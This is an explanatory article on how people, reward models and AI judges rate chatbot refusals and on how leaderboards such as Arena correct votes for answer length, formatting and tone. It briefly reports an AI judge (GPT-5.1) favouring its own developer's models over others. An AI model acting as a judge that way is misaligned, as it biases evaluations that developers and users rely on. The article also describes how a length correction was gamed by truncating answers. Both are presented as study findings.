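The chat logs record whether people left, but not what they thought of the refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States each ask a chatbot eight questions and rate the replies, which produced 3,840 ratings.

The questions sounded neutral, and the researchers supplied the motive. A participant might ask how to light a fire without matches as a camper, or as someone who planned to destroy evidence. GPT-4o had written five kinds of response to each question in advance:

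- A direct refusal declined without giving a reason.
- An explained refusal gave one.
- A redirection declined and offered related information.
- Partial compliance gave general information without usable detail, and did not mention that it was holding anything back.
- Full compliance answered the question.

The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, implied by the paper's regression.

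| Response | Satisfaction | Ethically appropriate | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.5 points and partial compliance by 1.4, so partial compliance avoided more than half of the loss. Giving a reason for refusing helped much less. User studies generally find that people prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives to bare ones, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), and these ratings fit that pattern. They also count against the idea that refusals lose votes on the Arena because they moralise, since people rated a refusal with a reason above one without when the question was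 the same.

In Zheng and colleagues' study, a direct refusal lowered average satisfaction by about 3.9 points when the participant's motive was harmless and by about 3 when it was harmful. These figures come from adding up the coefficients in their regression, which recovers the average ratings. Zheng and colleagues conclude that participants with a harmful motive reacted worse to refusals, but the individual coefficients mean little because the regression has a separate term for whether the response suited the motive, which the response and the motive already determine. Participants seem to have made some allowance for a refusal when they could see the reason for it, though this was small compared with the difference between a full answer and none.

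Partial compliance works partly because it looks like an answer. Participants rated it slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, although only the refusal made clear that the chatbot was withholding something. They saw one response at a time, whereas Arena voters would often see a vague answer next to a complete one. Even disclaimers did poorly against ordinary answers in Pasch's data.

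Because the researchers assigned the responses, the experiment is strong evidence that the response itself changed the ratings. Its weakness is that the participants were role-playing. None of them needed the fire, and the researchers had screened the answers for harmful content, so a full answer to someone with a bad motive did no damage.

### How reward models and AI judges rate refusals

Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o judge the same five kinds of response. The models often ranked partial compliance lowest among the ways of refusing, whereas people had ranked it highest. When the prompt stated a harmful motive, several models ranked a direct refusal above every other kind of response. Partial compliance, which is deliberately vague, may score badly because it helps users with good motives poorly and still gives something to users with bad ones.

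The reward models also ranked responses differently. On questions that looked harmful, two of them ranked full compliance first regardless of the user's motive, while others ranked it lower. Two developers who train on different reward models could therefore produce chatbots that handle these questions in opposite ways. The nine chatbots in the study seldom used partial compliance by default, which may reflect how reward models score it.

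Pasch found that AI judges were much more lenient towards ethical refusals than Arena voters were. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) used the method of Movva and colleagues to test newer judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged 27,734 response pairs from the Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment.

For answers that fulfilled a harmful request instead of refusing, the change in win rate was about six percentage points lower with GPT-5.1 and Claude as judges than with people. On a broader feature for granting sensitive requests, Claude was about four points below people, and the other two AI judges were close to them. Pasch found much larger gaps, but that study counted wins by answers that were definitely refusals, whereas this method averages over every pair in which a feature is active, even faintly.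 The smaller gaps are therefore not enough to conclude that AI judges have moved closer to human voters.

An AI judge's tendency to choose refusals can also look like favouritism towards its developer's models. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where it chose the OpenAI answer and people did not, the feature for fulfilling or refusing harmful requests was active. Wedgwood and colleagues think this probably explains part of the gap.

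### What belongs to the Arena

People dislike getting no answer in nearly every setting. PRISM's participants disliked it, as did HH-RLHF's annotators when the chatbot was merely evasive, and raters who were told what to want rather than having a request of their own. Those raters and the users in the chat logs disliked it even though they had no better answer alongside to compare it with.

Refusals do seem to lose almost every time only when users compare them with another chatbot's response. In the logs, about half of the well-measured cases showed no clear loss of users, and even in the case with the largest loss, some people were still willing to continue. An Arena user who would otherwise have reworded the question after a refusal has no reason to vote for the refusal when the other chatbot has already answered.

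People playing the part of someone with a bad motive also preferred an answer to a harmful request over a refusal, so this preference is less specific to the Arena than the contrast with HH-RLHF suggests. It seems to come from judging as the person who made the request. Annotators on a safety project can count harm to others against an answer, but Arena voters aren't instructed to do so.

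## How much do length and formatting help, and how are they corrected for?

Refusals made up only about 6% of the answers Pasch studied. In most battles both chatbots attempt the task, but one may write three paragraphs and the other a page of headings and bullet points. In the summer of 2024, users were puzzled that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top of the leaderboard, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. That August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* partly attributed these rankings to length and formatting and introduced a correction for them called style control.

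### Adding style to the regression

The ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking depends only on the two chatbots' strengths, written here as β. When A appears on the left and B on the right,

ln(odds that A wins) = β_A − β_B

Estimating the strengths starts with a table that has one row per battle and one column per chatbot. In each row, the chatbot on the left gets 1, the one on the right gets −1 and the others get 0. Logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a result with two outcomes, then finds the strengths that best fit the votes.

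Style control adds four columns to each row:

ln(odds that A wins) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z measures how much more of one feature A's answer has than B's. The features are length in tokens (the words and word fragments that chatbots read and write), headers, bold passages and lists. The last three are written in Markdown, typed symbols that the website displays as formatting. Each γ is the weight of one feature and is the same for every chatbot, so length in effect has its own Arena score.

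The regression estimates the strengths and the weights together. It can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because the length of a model's answers varies from battle to battle. If a model wins more often than usual when its answer is longer than usual, its overall strength cannot explain the difference, so the regression attributes the extra wins to length. The resulting strength estimates how the model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

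### Why the difference is relative

Twenty extra tokens are hard to notice in a long answer and obvious in a short one. LMSYS therefore divided the difference between the two answers by their sum:

(A − B)/(A + B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The same 20-token gap therefore counts 17 times as much for the shorter pair.

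The measure runs from −1 to 1. An answer with one header scores 1 against an answer with none, and so does an answer with ten. For features that many answers lack, the measure therefore mostly reflects which answer has any.

LMSYS then rescaled each measure so that one unit is one standard deviation, which puts the four weights on a common scale. For example, if the standard deviation of relative length were 0.3, an answer one unit longer than its rival would have nearly twice as many tokens.

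AlpacaEval, an automatic test, corrects for length differently. It starts from the plain difference in tokens and flattens very large gaps, so an answer 5,000 tokens longer gets little more credit than one 3,000 tokens longer. Under that method, the two 20-token gaps would count the same.

### How large the effects were

The table gives the weights from three versions of the regression, in log-odds per standard deviation.

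| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two equally strong chatbots give answers with the same formatting, but one answer is a standard deviation longer, the longer answer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 56%. Its log-odds of winning rise from 0 to 0.249, which gives odds of e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1. At 174 Arena points per unit of log-odds, the extra length is worth about 43 points.

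An increase of one standard deviation in lists adds about 5 points, in headers about 4 and in bold text about 3. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all three and on length would gain 56 points, more than three-quarters of them from length. LMSYS therefore called length the dominant factor and formatting a second-order one.

When the regression leaves out length, the weight on lists more than triples, the weight on bold text nearly triples and the weight on headers almost doubles. Long answers tend to contain more formatting, so a regression without length attributes some of length's effect to formatting. As a rough estimate of the overlap, if length accounts for the whole 0.08 rise in the weight on lists, an answer with one standard deviation more list items was also about a third of a standard deviation longer. Leaving out formatting raises the weight on length much less, from 0.249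 to 0.267.

### What moved in the 2024 ranking

Style control changes a model's score by an amount that depends on the style of its answers. A model whose answers were on average half a standard deviation longer than its opponents' would lose about 22 points, the advantage it had been getting from length, while a model with terse answers would gain points.

This table shows some of the resulting changes in the overall ranking, by the features in the correction.

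| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After the correction for style, two small models whose ranks had seemed too high dropped: GPT-4o mini by 5 places and Grok-2 mini by 12. Claude 3 Opus rose by 6. The leader stayed first, so style did not account for its position.

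These ranks make some of the changes look larger than they were, because models could share a rank. Five models in LMSYS's table shared sixth place, so a modest change in score could move a model past several others with similar scores.

Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, stayed sixth overall when the correction included all four features, although LMSYS wrote in its announcement that the model rose substantially. On hard prompts, a category of more demanding requests, it rose only from fourth to third. The correction moved other models much further in that category. Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, while GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 5th to 13th.

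Claude 3 Opus also shows that a feature with a small weight can greatly change one model's rank. Correcting for length alone raised it by two places, while correcting for formatting alone raised it by eight, probably because it used less formatting than its rivals. The formatting-only correction also inflates the weights on formatting, because they include part of the effect of length. With all four features in the regression, those weights shrink, and Claude 3 Opus gained six places instead of eight.

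### From an option to the default

Style control was at first an alternative view of the leaderboard and became the default in May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Arena's log has no entry for the change because the company began recording changes of method only that July, as its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains. Since the switch, scores on the text leaderboard have been style-controlled unless the reader selects the other view. Comparing a current score with one from 2024 can therefore mislead, even for the same model.

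The correction still uses the four original features: length, headers, list items and bold passages. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* described an extended version that also covers emotional tone and emojis, but Huang and colleagues, who copied the current method in October 2026, list only the original four. They count these over every turn of the conversation.

LMArena has changed other parts of the calculation. In July 2025 it revised how it weights frequent match-ups, which widened the margins of error. The position and same-developer terms from May 2026 work the same way as the style terms, each with its own column and weight. LMArena has also published its ranking code, Arena-Rank, with an example that builds the style-controlled leaderboard, so outsiders can run the calculation on the released votes.

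In August 2025 Arena stopped correcting for style on its search leaderboard, which ranks chatbots that search the web, and went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model after noticing that style had different effects there. Search answers carry links and citations, and a user may value a short answer that points to the right page. In that case, style weights estimated from ordinary chats could push the scores in the wrong direction.

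### What the correction changes now

The site still publishes the text ranking both with and without style control, so its effect on current models is visible. The next table compares scores from Arena's uncorrected list with the corrected scores in LLM Reference's copy of Arena's data, both from late October 2026. The vote counts in the two lists match, so the difference comes from the correction, not new votes.

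| Model | Without style control | With style control | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,526 (1st) | 1,517 (1st) | −9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,516 (2nd) | 1,509 (2nd) | −7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,513 (3rd) | 1,503 (5th) | −10 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Max) | 1,508 (4th) | 1,491 (13th) | −17 |
| Muse Wonder (Max) | 1,501 (7th) | 1,509 (3rd) | +8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1,498 (8th) | 1,496 (9th) | −2 |
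| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 1,491 (10th) | 1,496 (10th) | +5 |

Only the gaps between scores matter, and in this table the correction most changes the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Wonder. It turns a 7-point lead for Claude Opus 5 into an 18-point lead for Muse Wonder. This 25-point swing raises Muse Wonder's expected share of wins in decisive battles between the two from 49% to 53%.

A user would find four percentage points hard to notice, but the top models are so close together that Claude Opus 5 drops nine places. If length still had its 2024 weight and were the only difference, a 25-point swing would mean that Claude Opus 5's answers were, on average, a little over half a standard deviation longer than Muse Wonder's.

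The effect of style control on the Claude models has also reversed since 2024. It helped them then, because their answers were terser or more plainly formatted than their rivals'. In October 2026, all three Claude models in the table lost ground to Meta's under style control, presumably because Claude's answers have become longer or more heavily formatted relative to the competition.

### The size of the effect in later Arena votes

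The style weights from 2024 may no longer be exact, but LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the weights as fairly stable over time. It accompanied the 140k set, whose last votes were cast nearly a year after the original analysis.

Liu (2026) used the same set to test how well style alone predicts a vote. The regression covered about 98,000 battles and used 11 features of the text, including word count, bold text, bullet points and the number of paragraphs. It did not include which models wrote the answers or whether the answers were correct.

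Liu's regression would score a randomly chosen winning answer above a randomly chosen losing one 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was by far the strongest predictor, followed by bold text and paragraph structure. After controlling for other features, including paragraph count and numbered lists, more bullet points went with slightly fewer wins. Because of those controls, this result need not contradict LMSYS's positive weight for lists.

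The regression has no term for each model, so the weight on word count could reflect model quality. To check, Liu looked separately at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Style still predicted the winner in those battles, but only 58.5% of the time, and the weight on word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. Paragraphs and bullet points became relatively more important.

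Much of the apparent effect of length in the full set was therefore probably due to stronger models writing more. But the 0.14 is likely too low, because a model's overall win rate already includes any advantage from its usual length. If voters like length, a terse model with the same win rate as a wordy one must be better in some other way, so battles between them understate the advantage of length.

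Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when two models are evenly matched is too strong. The 58.5% figure is closer to chance than to a reliable prediction, so most votes in close battles must depend on something else.

### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, opened a rival leaderboard called SEAL Showdown in September 2025. Registered users chat with a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers them a comparison of its next answer with another model's. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the users as mostly casual, with about 60% making three or fewer comparisons. Coding accounts for 12.4% of the prompts, about half its share in the Arena's 140k set.

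Longer answers also won more often here. The answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These figures appear to count ties in the total. If they do, and the side of the screen made no difference, about 13% of these comparisons were ties and the longer answer won about 77% of the rest.

That is as large as the effect of a 210-point lead on the Arena, but it doesn't measure how much voters favor length alone. Two thousand tokens is about 1,500 English words, and two answers seldom differ by that much unless one is very short or the other is very long. The figures also don't account for which models wrote the answers.

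To separate these effects, Scale AI used the same kind of regression as the Arena, with three style features: length, the number of Markdown elements and the time each answer took to load. For each feature, it used the plain difference between the two answers, so a 20-token gap counts the same whether the answers are long or short. Preference rose with all three features. Scale AI published the effect on the ranking, part of which is shown in the table, but not the regression weights.

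| Model | Original rank | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

For Google's Gemini models, which wrote the longest answers, length mattered more than formatting or loading time. Correcting for it moved Gemini 2.5 Pro out of first place and halved the standing of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Correcting for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3, which often answered without Markdown, from ninth to fifth, and moved every other model by at most two places. Correcting for loading time lowered o3, and with all three corrections it was ninth again.

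The result for loading time is surprising, since people seldom enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the link. For instance, a model may take longer because it is doing more useful work, and users may simply prefer the better answer. The correction takes points away from slow models in either case.

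### Newer estimates from two other platforms

Huang and colleagues applied the Arena's method to a small platform of their own. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors to a conference and to a website voted on the results. The agents then used those votes to train improved versions for a second round of voting. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes.

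The next table compares their weights with those from 2024, all rounded to two decimals. The figures after ± are approximate 95% margins of error.

| Feature | First round | Second round | Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 ± 0.20 | 0.39 ± 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Lists | 0.29 ± 0.18 | 0.22 ± 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Headers | −0.01 ± 0.18 | 0.12 ± 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Bold | 0.22 ± 0.21 | −0.01 ± 0.16 | 0.02 |

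Both length estimates are compatible with the Arena's, though their margins of error are wide. The weight on lists was clearly larger than the Arena's in both rounds. Bold text seemed to matter a good deal in the first round and not at all in the second.

Voters' preferences about bold text probably did not change within a fortnight. The first set of weights is based on only 795 votes and the second on 1,096, so the effects of features that tend to occur together are hard to separate. The totals are steadier. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features would gain about 0.7 in either round, compared with about 0.3 on the Arena in 2024. These voters did not necessarily care more about style, because a standard deviation may be a larger difference here. In the first round, for example, one chatbot's typical answer was only 61 tokens long.

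The correction also affected the top of this ranking, where it cut the first-round lead of NVIDIA's own version of the chatbot over the best agent-trained version from 21 points to one.

The French government's arena, Compar:IA, has far more votes. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 decisive battles in French among 116 models. They measured only what each chatbot had written by the time the user voted.

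They found the same overlap among features as LMSYS had. When they tested bold text alone, an increase of one standard deviation raised the odds of winning by 27%. The figure fell to 19% when they added the other formatting features to the regression, and to 11% when they also added length and several measures of language. The effect of lists fell from 17% to 7% and then to about 2%, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

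Length raised the odds by 8.3% in the full regression, less than bold text did. On the Arena in 2024, a standard deviation of length had raised them by 28%, but the two figures are not comparable because Zilinskas and colleagues used plain differences and LMSYS used relative ones. The French figure also probably understates the total effect of length. One of the language measures in the regression, the share of distinct words in an answer, falls automatically as a text gets longer, so part of the effect of length is attributed to that measure. When the regression contained only formatting and length, length had the largest weight.

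Zilinskas and colleagues also found that answers with a more varied vocabulary were more likely to win, with 16.8% higher odds for each standard deviation. They measured variety within stretches of 50 words so that length would hardly affect it. The Arena does not measure vocabulary variety, so two answers that it counts as equal in style may still differ in ways associated with winning.

Correcting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The models that used the most formatting fell furthest. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b dropped 48 places, and the French model Mistral Large dropped 33. Correcting for formatting alone had already moved Mistral Large from third place to 24th.

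## Does the correction separate style from substance?

Style control deducts points for the extra words in an answer, regardless of their content. Suppose two chatbots explain how to cook dried kidney beans. The first says to soak them overnight, then simmer them until soft. The second adds a step, boiling them hard for ten minutes, because undercooked kidney beans are poisonous. If the second had instead added an equally long sentence about how popular the beans are, the deduction would be the same, though a careful voter would reward the safety step and ignore the padding.

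The main objection to style control is therefore that it can remove quality along with length. As an invented example, suppose half of all longer answers add something useful and win 62% of decisive battles, while the other half add only padding and win 50%. On average, longer answers then win 56%, which matches the 43-point effect the Arena estimated in 2024 for one standard deviation of length. The table compares three equally capable models on those assumptions.

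| Model | Score from votes alone | Score after correcting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0 | 0 |
| Longer answers with useful steps | +85 | +42 |
| Longer answers with padding | 0 | −43 |

The correction removes half of the lead that the model with useful steps earned. It also puts the padded model behind the terse one, although voters liked them equally.

When LMSYS introduced the correction, it acknowledged that style and substance can be hard to separate. It gave the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better. LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and formatting, but the October 2026 ranking still used a regression on ordinary votes.

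Giving each model its own strength in the regression accounts for its average quality, but not for differences in quality among its answers. A model's longer answers may also be its more complete ones. Caoui makes this point about the economic study of Arena votes, where the length estimate probably reflects a preference for completeness as well as for length.

### What the four features miss

Critics can also object that counting tokens, headers, lists and bold passages leaves much of style uncorrected, including tables. Caoui estimates that including a table raised the odds of winning by about 23% for the average user, with length and the other formatting held equal. The share of answers with a table rose from 2% in the summer of 2024 to 10% a year later. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini used tables in roughly 30% to 40% of their answers, while Claude models rarely did.

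A 23% rise in the odds of winning equals about 36 Arena points in a battle where only one answer has a table. A model that used tables in a third of its answers, against rivals that never did, would gain about 12 points overall. Style control would count those points as part of the model's strength. It also has no features for tone or vocabulary.

Tables can also make an answer more useful. Caoui found that they helped most with requests for information and practical advice and tended to hurt in writing tasks, which suggests that voters liked them where they suited the task. Adding tables to the correction would therefore remove more of the effect of style, but also more of the effect of quality. The same applies to any feature that good answers tend to share.

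### An earlier correction, for AI judges

The Arena borrowed the idea from AlpacaEval, in which a version of GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) that a developer could easily raise a score by asking for longer answers. The baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

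Their regression has terms for the chatbot, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. After fitting it, they set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate. The concise version then scored 41.9% and the detailed one 51.6%.

The corrected ranking also agreed better with the Arena's. Across 38 chatbots, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although a difference of that size could be chance. The closer match suggests that the AI judge favoured length more than the Arena's human voters did. It doesn't show that those voters were biased, because the Arena did not yet correct for length.

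Correcting for length also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that compared well with the baseline's and were about as long. The regression attributed the losses to length, so the altered GPT-4, which had won 3.7% of comparisons, got a corrected score of 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length effect lowered this to 12.2%. The trick should be harder on the Arena, where all models share one length weight that no single model can change much.

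Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare chatbots as if their answers were equally long. That makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether a new model is more capable or just wordier, but less sense for someone choosing a chatbot, who will have to read its answers at their usual length.

### Information or mere length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. They divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of content, which they measure with conditional entropy. This rises when a text adds new material but not when it repeats itself.

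In a test of the idea, GPT-4 compared altered versions of its own answers with the originals. Answers pasted three times over, which made them longer without adding information, won less than half the time. Concise answers and answers filled with broad, unrelated detail also lost, while answers that covered the subject thoroughly won.

This judge clearly did not reward every kind of added length. But repetition and irrelevant detail are crude padding, and a fluent introduction or closing summary would be harder to spot.

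Hu and colleagues also asked people to choose between answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that three kinds of GPT-4 answer won, first against AlpacaEval's standard answers and then against answers in the same 200-word length range. The middle column is the AI judge's length-controlled score.

| Kind of answer | People, standard comparison | Length-controlled score | People, similar length |
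|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

When the answers compared were of similar length, people's choices moved a little under halfway back to 50% in every row. Length and the content that came with it therefore accounted for nearly half of each advantage or disadvantage. The true share may be larger, because two answers in the same length range can still differ by up to 200 words.

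For concise answers, the length-controlled score was 24 points above people's choices in the standard comparison, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the correction is unreliable. That test is unfair because the score estimates what would happen if the answers were equally long. The last column is a better standard, and the score differed from it by about 2 to 10 points. The largest error was for the answers written to be detailed, relevant and logical. People still preferred them at similar length, but the correction removed their whole advantage, which is the kind of mistake we would expect if the main objection is right.

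Evidence also suggests that people notice missing content more readily than wrong content. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) had crowd workers, experts and AI judges compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short. A reader can see at a glance that an answer is thin, but may have to look up a date to find that it is wrong. The result shows that a longer answer can win without being better, though not that padding wins, because the short answers may have left out things the reader needed. Correcting for length doesn't help voters spot factual errors.

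Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a similar pattern in ratings from the PRISM dataset. Participants tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, but the density of names and numbers in an answer made almost no difference to that impression. Length also raised ratings more when the prompt was long or the subject controversial, which fits the information account, since those questions usually need fuller answers.

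### Why did HUMAINE find no advantage for length?

In the HUMAINE study, people recruited by the research company Prolific talk to two anonymous chatbots and compare them. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers votes up to June 2026. Among decisive votes, being one standard deviation more verbose than its rival slightly lowered a chatbot's odds of winning, multiplying them by 0.96. On the Arena in 2024, one standard deviation of length multiplied the odds by 1.28.

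This could be because the voters differ, since HUMAINE draws on the general population of Britain and the United States, while the Arena's users lean towards technical work. But PRISM also recruited its participants, and they preferred longer answers. Chen and colleagues found that an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, with the prompt, the model and other features of the text held constant. Longer answers also did better among SEAL Showdown's mostly casual users.

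HUMAINE's participants judge whole conversations, whereas most Arena battles last a single turn. Long answers may become tiring after several turns. PRISM offers some support for this: the effect of length fell to 1.8 points in later turns, though it was still positive. However, the two answers in those turns came from the same model, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

The models are also newer. PRISM's answers had a median length of 57 words, while the average Arena answer grew from 563 tokens in 2024 to 995 in 2025. In Caoui's analysis of those Arena votes, longer answers did better in every kind of task. Newer models could account for some of the difference, but measuring how much would require token counts from 2026 votes.

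The different controls used in HUMAINE and the Arena explain very little of the gap between their results. HUMAINE's odds ratio was 0.94 without adjusting for model strength and 0.96 with the adjustment. The Arena also controls for formatting, but removing that control made its length effect slightly larger.

The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Prolific had an AI judge score the features of each conversation, and its verbosity figures do not look like word counts. It reports that the winner was the wordier answer only about 15% of the time. Almost every pair has a longer answer by word count, so 15% would mean that voters overwhelmingly chose the shorter one, which contradicts an odds ratio close to 1. Both figures would make sense if the judge used a coarse rating on which most pairs tied.

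An AI judge asked about verbosity will probably look for needless words, so it may not count a long answer as verbose if the length was needed. In Prolific's interpretation, long answers win when they are complete and lose when they are empty. If so, HUMAINE's measure is closer to a measure of padding, while the Arena's token count includes both padding and content. The two results would then be compatible, and much of the Arena's length effect would come from content. Counting the tokens in HUMAINE's conversations would test this, but Prolific does not release them.

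### Do people who ask for brevity choose it?

Some HUMAINE participants complained about a chatbot's length and then voted for it anyway. One described the winner as writing "a thesis every time".

PRISM's opening survey included questions about how much people valued qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety, but none about length, so Chen and colleagues searched the comments that participants wrote after each conversation. They found that 7% of participants had asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% for longer ones. A human reader's check showed that the search had missed most such requests, so both shares are too low.

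People who asked for shorter answers rewarded length less. The pattern held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so it wasn't just a reaction to the answers being rated. The relative importance people gave to different priorities in the survey did not predict how much they rewarded length.

For most of these people, though, wanting brevity weakened the preference for longer answers without reversing it. The paper estimates that someone who had asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations would still rate an answer about 2.5 points higher for each additional standard deviation of length. Someone who had asked every time would be close to indifferent to length, but this estimate is an extrapolation because few participants asked that consistently.

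PRISM's short answers also limit what this can show about the Arena, since a person may find 57 words too few and 700 too many. If tastes follow a bell curve, Chen and colleagues' estimates imply that about one PRISM participant in eleven preferred shorter answers, and Caoui's imply that about one Arena user in four did. The Arena figure is uncertain because the data contain only about 1.5 battles per user, but a larger minority would make sense there because the answers are much longer. The Arena's correction uses a single length weight, so it cannot reflect such differences in taste.

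### How much of users' gain comes from more capable models?

Caoui used the Arena votes to estimate how much more valuable chatbots became to their users between July 2024 and July 2025, and why. Caoui first estimated the value of the chatbots available at each date, then recalculated the 2025 value as if answers still had the average length, formatting, readability and tone of 2024. Caoui attributed the remaining gain to model intelligence, measured mainly with benchmark scores.

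Assuming people choose the best chatbot for each request, the value to the average user rose by 38%. Intelligence accounted for 61% of that gain overall, 71% for coding and 56% for practical advice. Assuming people stay with one company, the value rose by 54%, and intelligence accounted for 58% of the gain.

These shares depend on treating length as style. Caoui estimates that the total gain was 1.75 units of value when people choose a chatbot for each request, and that the growth in average length was worth about 0.25. If all of that 0.25 reflected more complete answers, the share for intelligence would rise from 61% to roughly 75%. The December 2025 draft mentions a version of the analysis that counts length as intelligence but does not report its results.

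The growing number of chatbots pushes the other way. The study compares 11 models in 2024 with 22 in 2025. It calculates the value of a set of models as

value = ln(e^v₁ + e^v₂ + … + e^vₙ)

where each v is what one model's answer is worth to the user. Doubling the number of models adds ln 2, or about 0.69, even if the new ones are no better than the old. The study credits 1.06 units to intelligence, so well over half of that could come from having more models to choose from.

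The comparison between tasks is more reliable, because doubling the number of models adds the same amount to each. The gain from length, formatting, readability and tone was about twice as large for practical advice as for coding.

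## Do voters prefer a warm and confident tone?

Style control does not adjust for tone, such as whether an answer opens by expressing delight at the question. In April 2025, after noticing that newer models sounded more emotional, LMArena tested an extended correction called sentiment control, which added tone and emojis to the regression.

### Tone in the regression

LMArena used an AI classifier, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to assign one of five tones to the chatbot's answers in each conversation. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, "positive" meant friendly and supportive, and "neutral" meant calm and factual. "Negative" included mild criticism or dismissiveness, while "very negative" included anger, sarcasm and strong dismissal. LMArena instructed the classifier to ignore the user's messages and judge only how the chatbot expressed itself.

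Each tone then got its own column and weight in the regression. The table gives the weights with length and formatting also included.

| Feature | Weight (log-odds) | Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | 41 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 5 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 3 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −4 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −7 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | −1 |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −1 |

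The weight on length was about eight times the weight on a very positive tone, which was no larger than the weight on headers.

The table makes tone look even less important than it is, though. If LMArena scaled the new features as LMSYS had scaled the old ones, the points show the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, not the full effect of having a tone. Length differs in nearly every battle, but a tone is either present or absent, and adding an uncommon tone is a change of more than one standard deviation.

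LMArena did not publish how common each tone was, so the full effect takes some guessing. Suppose that 10% of answers are very positive, half are neutral, and the tones of the two answers in a battle are unrelated. The standard deviations are then 0.42 and 0.71. Replacing a neutral tone with a very positive one removes the neutral penalty and adds the very positive bonus:

0.0285/0.42 + 0.0258/0.71 ≈ 0.10

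That is about 18 Arena points, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to about 53%, but less than half the gain from one standard deviation of extra length.

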